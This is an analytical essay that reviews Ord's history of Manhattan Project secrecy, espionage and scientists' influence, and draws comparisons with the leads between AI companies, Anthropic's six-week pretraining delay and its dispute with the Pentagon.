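| | Isolation of plutonium, early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |
| Implosion | Los Alamos reorganises around it, August 1944 | October 1944 or March 1945 | 2 or 7 months |

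(Ord gives both dates for implosion. His list of leaks has March 1945, while his entry on the American physicist Theodore Hall has Hall describing the implosion bomb to the Soviets in October 1944.)

Ord's range fits if the lags are measured from when a team confirmed an idea or committed itself to it. Measured from the first correct insight, they reach almost four years. The later starting point is probably the right one for AI, since a company hardly has a lead to protect until it knows that an idea works. But the table includes only secrets that got out, and only to the one country that was good at stealing them. Germany and Japan seem to have learned very little.

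The range also only partly supports Ord's conclusion that rivals would be close behind and that there would be "almost no lead time" for safety. This follows if ideas leak after two months, but if they take two years, the leader has a lead of at least two years, which is a long time in AI.

Ord raises the objection that Soviet spying may have been exceptional. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in its spy networks and could recruit from communist societies, which by one estimate had about 150 members in cells at Cambridge University alone. It was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it industrial goods and information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officials called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease". Recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to the good of the world than to money.

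Ord still guesses that spying will remain very effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate spies as communism once did. AI companies may not need spies to learn about each other, because their researchers can move to a competitor. Physicists could not move between Los Alamos and Berlin in this way.

### What secrecy and success gave away

Soviet physicists worked out that the United States must be building a bomb when well-known American physicists and chemists stopped publishing. Ord is not sure whether there was any realistic way to avoid this.

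Another leak came from the Smyth Report, a public account of the project that Groves commissioned because he expected scientists to talk after the war. The report established what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for disclosing. It was published on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and left out implosion. The first edition contained one sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The second edition omitted that sentence. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the omission that the problem was important.

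After Hiroshima, nobody could hide that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, a government that tried to build one risked spending a fortune and getting nothing, which Ord compares to an auction where the losing bidders also pay. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, when its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again straight after Hiroshima.

AI companies give away this kind of information whenever they release a better model, and they sometimes publish it for the sake of safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models had done in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He proposed that companies use this measure to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered with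 the figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. They include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such figures may help companies slow down together, but every rival also learns from them that a further improvement is possible.

### Leaked ideas and finished weapons

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years, so without spies the gap might have been five or six years. Kurchatov thought that captured German uranium alone brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

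Britain is an even better example of how far behind a rival could be despite knowing the key ideas for the atomic bomb. British scientists had worked inside Los Alamos, yet Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, seven years after the Americans. A rival also needed factories, uranium and money.

The gaps were shorter for later weapons, when the Soviet Union had a nuclear industry to build on. By Ord's dates, it was three years behind the United States with a true fusion bomb and one year behind with intercontinental missiles. The leading AI developers likewise already have data centres, so these shorter gaps are probably a better guide to what would follow a leak today.

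AI projects also face the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which has no real counterpart in the bomb programme. The thief has the finished model and needs only enough computers to run it, whereas someone who stole the implosion design still had to make the plutonium.

### How far behind AI rivals are

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the 6 to 12 month gap is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail the American frontier.

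Comparing released models can give a misleading picture of the gap between leading companies, because they hold some models back. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best it has released. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, so outsiders can't easily judge the gap between the two companies.

These leads fall within Ord's range, but they don't show that he is right about the cause. Rivals may be close because of their own research, published papers or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). American AI companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models, but that doesn't show how much distillation helped.

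Ord's second premise seems too generous to the developers because of distillation. Even a company that guards its research perfectly gives rivals something to copy whenever it sells access to a model. But companies can make distillation harder. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley guesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have already done so and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result.

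How much a leaked idea would help depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from ideas or from computing power. Kaplan writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that people often overestimate the figure. If so, stolen ideas would be worth more to an AI company than they were to the Soviet bomb programme, because less of the remaining work is industrial. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that this also undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models, and that the largest may well have used more.

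Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>. In that model, a rival with the same researchers and a quarter of the computing power would progress at about 54% of the leader's pace. A leak would help such a rival a great deal, because it could skip the failed experiments that the leader has already run.

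This has a limit, because some algorithms work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A rival with few chips would gain little from stealing that technique, but a large Chinese company would probably gain much more.

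Ord's conclusion is therefore stronger than his argument for it. Leaked ideas did not bring the Soviet Union close behind the United States in 1945, but several AI developers are already close to one another, and would be even without spying. A company that left all its safety work to the end would have a few months for it, perhaps a year if it worried only about China.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

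Anthropic has used a little of its lead this way. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

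Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, and a larger share of any lead over American rivals. Amodei calls it "very substantial".

The delay is probably much shorter for the field than for Anthropic, because its competitors can keep training, so the date when somebody builds a dangerous system may hardly move. The delay is therefore useful mainly for the work Anthropic does in the meantime. Better security for the weights could help protect the rest of its lead.

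Some readers doubt that it is a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. The unreleased November model fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. The transfer of staff is better evidence that the company is giving something up.

The delay also exposes a gap in Ord's advice, because starting safety work early helps only if that work goes fast enough. Anthropic says it has always devoted a substantial part of its effort to AI risks alongside its capability work. Yet Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) concluded that this was not enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

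### Secrecy and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the scientists' work. In the summer of 1942, a group under Oppenheimer and Teller was studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger fusion explosion. Teller noticed that either kind of bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth. Even a single test might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans, and that reaction might spread around the world and kill everyone.

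Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced even Teller that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had seemed possible only because he had made very pessimistic assumptions.

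Ord gives the scientists credit for checking, since other teams might have dismissed the worry. He is less happy that no outsider reviewed the calculations and that the people who made them wanted their country to have the bomb. He also questions whether a handful of scientists from one nation should have decided for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg never told him definitively whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty. If Teller had been right, a secret German test could have ignited the atmosphere just as an American one could. The Americans would then have had to choose between keeping their programme secret and warning their enemy.

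Ord distrusts the 1942 calculations mainly because of a mistake American scientists made twelve years later. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 used lithium as its main fuel. The designers at Los Alamos assumed that only one isotope, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, contributed more. The yield was three times the 5 megatons they had predicted and more than a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion spread radiation over a much larger area than they had planned for.

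Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation needed to be below 1%, and that the later mistake at Castle Bravo makes it hard to be that confident. One mistake can't establish an error rate, and the two problems were different. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion, while the 1942 group was asking whether ignition was possible even on pessimistic assumptions. Pessimistic assumptions leave room for large errors in the numbers, but they protect less against leaving out a whole reaction, which was the mistake in 1954. Ord's doubt is therefore reasonable, even if his 1% figure is only a rough standard.

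Ord suggests two checks that a secret project could have made. A "red team" could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of disaster was too high. A separate group of atomic scientists could have analysed the problem from the beginning, to see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons. The project could have made both checks without publishing anything, although everyone involved would still have been on the same side in the war.

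AI companies can bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but it could delete non-public information from what METR wrote. METR freely states its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the deletions and list important evidence it wasn't able to discuss, but the public can't check most of the reasons for its conclusions.

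## What the scientists could influence, and control of the bomb after the war

The scientists who feared igniting the atmosphere could settle the question with their own calculations, but they had much less control over what governments would do with a working bomb. Scientists can influence a new technology by getting a programme started, helping to decide how its products are used, and shaping the political order afterwards. On Ord's evidence, the atomic scientists did a great deal to start the British and American programmes but had little effect on the bombing of Japan or on relations with the Soviet Union.

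### Getting the American programme started

In the summer of 1939 Szilard was looking for money for uranium research. Columbia University was reluctant to help, and the Army and Navy refused. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US Department of Energy, he and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove to Einstein's summer house on Long Island on 16 July to ask for his support. Over the next two weeks they planned a letter from Einstein to Roosevelt. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October. Ten days later a new government committee on uranium first met, and Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended.

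This letter led to the committee under Briggs that achieved so little, yet people often credit the letter with the whole Manhattan Project. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that it "precipitated" the project, and the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico calls it vital. Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it safer. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, judges Szilard's predictions favourably but says his committee "does not appear to have caused the later acceleration" of the American work. The historian James Hershberg agrees about the timing. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *James Hershberg's Interview*, he dates serious American interest to 1941, when Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime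 science office, and his deputy James Conant got rid of Briggs's committee.

Oliphant's visit that year is more likely to have changed something. He told Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, about the British results that Briggs had kept to himself, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Bush also received the British report through official channels that autumn, so Oliphant may only have brought the American programme forward by some months. Ord lists Bush among the people who held the work back, which is hard to reconcile with Hershberg's account unless Bush changed his mind in 1941.

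That list has sixteen entries, and Ord thinks some of these people may have changed the date of a working bomb by a year or more. He admits that it favours people whose actions were easy to observe and happened to have large effects, so it is a poor guide to what a determined person could expect to achieve. It better shows what kind of effect people had. Nearly all the scientists on it sped the bomb up, slowed it down or gave its secrets away. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman are the only people on it who made decisions about using the bomb. Niels Bohr is included for a plan that nobody carried out.

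### The order to leave policy alone

When Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not give such advice. He assigned nuclear policy to a small committee, and Bush told the scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy ideas. According to Ord, Bush's diaries make clear that he did this partly to silence Lawrence, who had just helped persuade Washington to take the bomb seriously, and Arthur Compton.

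Ord calls this "a large mistake". The bomb later threatened the survival of the United States, and the politicians spent very little time thinking about it. Much of the best thinking on policy came from the scientists. He suggests the government could have commissioned written advice from them and made clear that it did not have to follow it, as it later did with the research organisation RAND.

Scientists weren't entirely excluded from policy, because Bush, an engineer, and Conant, a chemist, both sat on the policy committee. But they were also responsible for delivering a bomb and had little time to think about the world after it. Ord's remedy would have taken little effort, and it is hard to see what harm it could have done, though it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the advice.

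### Bohr's plan

Bohr expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb too, and he feared an arms race. The Soviets might be more willing to agree on controls if Britain and the United States told them about the project beforehand, whereas learning of it only when the first bomb fell would give them good reason to distrust their allies. Ord describes Bohr's plan as sharing the weapon with the Soviets before its use. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarises a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis that describes a more modest plan, in which the Allies would reveal that the project existed in the hope of building goodwill.

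Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to persuade Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand. This is partly right, since Roosevelt had sent Bohr an encouraging message through the judge Felix Frankfurter early in 1944, but Bohr met Churchill before he met Roosevelt. He saw Churchill in May and failed to persuade him. In August, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed the Soviets should be approached and that he thought Churchill would change his mind. The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park and secretly agreed to keep the programme hidden, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance.

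Roosevelt already knew Churchill's view when he told Bohr what Bohr wanted to hear, and he later agreed in writing to the opposite. Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps he had only been polite, but the friendly conversation committed him to nothing. This order of events matters because in Ord's version Bohr won Roosevelt over and Churchill stood in the way, which implies that a better meeting with Churchill might have saved the plan.

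Ord thinks the plan had little downside in hindsight, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. He is less sure that it was wise given what was known in 1944, or that it would have prevented the Cold War. The spying also weakens the case for the plan, because Stalin already knew about the project and would have learned from an announcement only that his allies were willing to make it.

### The demonstration and the petition

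By the spring of 1945 some scientists were trying to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on a city. Szilard argued against it in Washington in May, but Oppenheimer disagreed. In June, Szilard and several colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, calling for a peaceful demonstration to show the Japanese what they faced. The Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb, asked its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a demonstration could work. The Nuclear Museum quotes their answer: "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

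Ord counts the panel's search among the scientists' attempts to avoid using the bomb, and says that they gave up reluctantly. That is generous, because the Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used against Japan without warning, and the panel in effect agreed. An article in the CERN Courier describes Compton and Oppenheimer as mediators between colleagues who wanted to deny Britain and America the political advantage of sole possession of the bomb and politicians who wanted that advantage. The scientists with the best access to power were therefore not on Szilard's side. This also counts against Ord's hopes for commissioned advice, at least by 1945, because when the government finally asked its scientists about policy, they endorsed what it already planned to do.

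The scientists also disagreed about what would make the world safer. Most thought dropping the bomb would set a precedent for dropping more. In early July, Teller suggested that people who had seen what the weapon did would instead be more determined never to use it again. Ord thinks both effects are real and doesn't know which is larger. If Teller was right, a successful demonstration might have saved Hiroshima but made a later nuclear war more likely.

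Szilard then appealed to the president. A copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard 1945) dated 14 July begins by saying that the decision whether to use the bomb is Truman's. The signatories write that they had feared a German atomic attack, but that Germany's defeat has removed the danger. In the final version of 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and had still refused, and to consider the arms race that might follow. Neither Truman nor his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

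Ord writes that the petition went through James Byrnes, "the soon-to-be secretary of state", who opposed it. He seems to have conflated two events. Szilard had visited Byrnes at the end of May, before Byrnes took office, and did not persuade him. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, which Ord rightly calls a terrible reason for bombing anyone. By 17 July Byrnes had been secretary of state for two weeks and was with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany. The petition went up the army's chain of command instead. Szilard gave it to Compton, it reached Groves on about 25 July, and Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office.

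Ord's general point still holds after the correction, and may even be stronger, because Szilard had to send his objection through the general whose job was to finish the bomb. But prompt delivery probably wouldn't have changed much, since the president's committee and its four eminent scientists had advised him to go ahead.

### The dispute over "unconditional surrender"

Truman later defended the bombing by saying he had warned Japan. Ord objects that the warning, the Potsdam Declaration, didn't mention a new kind of weapon and repeated the demand for unconditional surrender, which the Japanese particularly opposed. On Ord's account, this demand helped make the atomic bombings necessary, and the word "unconditional" became part of it only because of "a verbal mistake" by Roosevelt at the end of the Casablanca conference in January 1943. Churchill backed Roosevelt up to avoid showing any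 division, and both were then too proud to retreat.

A reader challenged the story after the report came out, with evidence from the weeks before the supposed slip:

- **End of December 1942:** the American chiefs of staff recommended that Roosevelt grant no armistice until the enemy offered unconditional surrender.
- **7 January 1943:** Roosevelt told them he would support the idea at Casablanca.
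- **20 January:** Churchill asked his cabinet about announcing a demand for the "unconditional surrender" of Germany and Japan, and added that Roosevelt liked the idea.
- **22–23 January:** somebody drafted notes for the press conference that contained the demand.
- **24 January:** Roosevelt announced it. Photographs show him holding a document, presumably those notes.

Ord replied that he had followed Richard Rhodes, who relies on Roosevelt's later story that the phrase had "popped into my mind" because people used to call General Grant "Old Unconditional Surrender". Ord accepted that the documents made matters less clear, but thought some mystery remained. His critic agreed that Churchill might well have been surprised, since the official communiqué had left the phrase out, but still advised against using the episode as an example of a simple mistake with terrible consequences.

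The critic has the stronger argument. Papers written before the event are better evidence than a politician's later anecdote, and Roosevelt could have been surprised by his own timing without inventing the policy on the spot. Ord should drop the lesson about a careless word. His complaint about Potsdam still stands, because it doesn't depend on where the phrase came from. A government that issues an ultimatum should say what it is threatening and consider whether it needs everything it is demanding. Ord also claims that the bombs were necessary only because of the demand for unconditional surrender. That requires Japan to have been ready to accept milder terms in time, which he doesn't show.

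### Why the scientists had so little say

Ord concludes that the scientists showed foresight and had "some notable successes", but that their efforts did not obviously do good overall. They helped bring the bomb into the world sooner, and spies among them helped the Soviet Union build its own, while the plans that might have limited the damage failed.

Burja and Lerangis conclude from those failures that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. Fame, knowledge of the subject, good arguments and meetings with presidents are not enough. Szilard had reached a similar view. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes his plan for a "Bund", a society that would select gifted and benevolent teenagers and train them as a self-renewing leadership class.

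Langosco accepts a weaker version of the thesis, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved well. Oliphant's case counts against the stronger version, since he held no office in the United States and still helped to change its policy. A commenter on Langosco's post, Ramiro, adds other cases in which scientific advice did lead to controls, including the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He doubts that the people behind them had more influence than Bohr and Szilard, and thinks governments' interests were closer to what the experts recommended. Szilard also had bad luck, because he had just heard that his memorandum would probably reach Roosevelt when the radio announced Roosevelt's death.

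Ramiro's explanation fits the wartime record best. Oliphant was offering a powerful weapon to a government at war, whereas Bohr and Szilard were asking it to give up an advantage, so they could have failed even if they had been much better at politics.

Other writers think the scientists had more power, and so deserve more blame. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and a moral responsibility to match. Klare (2025), in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, writes that the leaders of Los Alamos chose to speed up their work after Germany's defeat. Oppenheimer could not have decided whether to bomb Hiroshima, but he could have refused to help, and so could others. First-rate physicists were scarce, so a large group threatening to leave in 1943 or 1944 would have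 had real bargaining power. There is little sign that they considered it, and Rotblat left alone. By July 1945 the bomb existed, and the threat would have been much less effective.

The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. An article republished by Portside describes how Szilard, James Franck and scores of colleagues lectured, wrote essays, founded associations and started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. With allies in Congress, and against the Army's wishes, they also helped win support for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved nuclear weapons development from the Army to a civilian agency. But this success was within the United States, and the same law forbade sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, even Britain.

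### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe examine the postwar attempt at international control of the bomb. In March 1946 an American government committee published a plan, largely Oppenheimer's work, for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspection alone would be enough, because inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with a reactor it was allowed to have. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

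Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent.

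The plan got remarkably far, given that the United States was offering to surrender its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe infer that a dangerous enough technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but they warn that this support may be fragile or cynical. Some American officials could comfortably back the plan because they expected the Soviets to reject it. The Soviets were already developing their own bomb and saw little reason to trust an authority on which their rivals would have a majority.

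Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's timetable required the Soviets to open their country and stop their programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. In a passage that Langosco quotes, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have made international control succeed in 1945 or 1946, and that success would have required "radically different historical circumstances".

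This is a serious problem for the view that the scientists failed because they lacked political skill, but less of one for Bohr, who wanted to start in 1944, before there was a bomb to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe still think technical experts can play a critical part if they understand politics, and that secrecy may do harm by keeping officials and the public badly informed. They expect governments to muddle through rather than follow a grand strategy. Anyone with a plan for controlling AI should probably have it ready early, and should ask what each side would have to give up first.

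### Company heads, employees and the Pentagon

The people who build AI have a kind of power that Szilard never had. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic can each decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people, though less directly, because the harm would come from what other people did with the model. Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning about concentrated power. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to strike first.

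By Burja and Lerangis's standard, these executives should succeed where Bohr failed, because the decision is theirs. Amodei did not need to petition anyone before delaying the training of Anthropic's next model. But he can restrain only his own company, and most AI researchers are much like the physicists in Chicago, who had views on how their work should be used but no authority over it. They can, however, leave. Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now runs the safety organisation LawZero, has written an open letter asking workers at the frontier companies to consider doing so. A large group that left together would be harder to replace than Rotblat was. Their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the research, so they could easily repeat the physicists' mistake of waiting too long.

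Executives also have less control once a government wants their product. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company sought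 a new hearing on 13 October, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic has done better than Szilard. It could name its conditions before handing anything over, argue in public and take the government to court, where it won one of two cases. Groves could just shelve Szilard's petition. But the appeals court treated Anthropic's continuing control over Claude, which the company would need to enforce any limits, as a reason for the military to distrust it. The Pentagon can also buy models from a competitor that asks for fewer promises, so a single company that refuses may lose a customer without changing what the military does.
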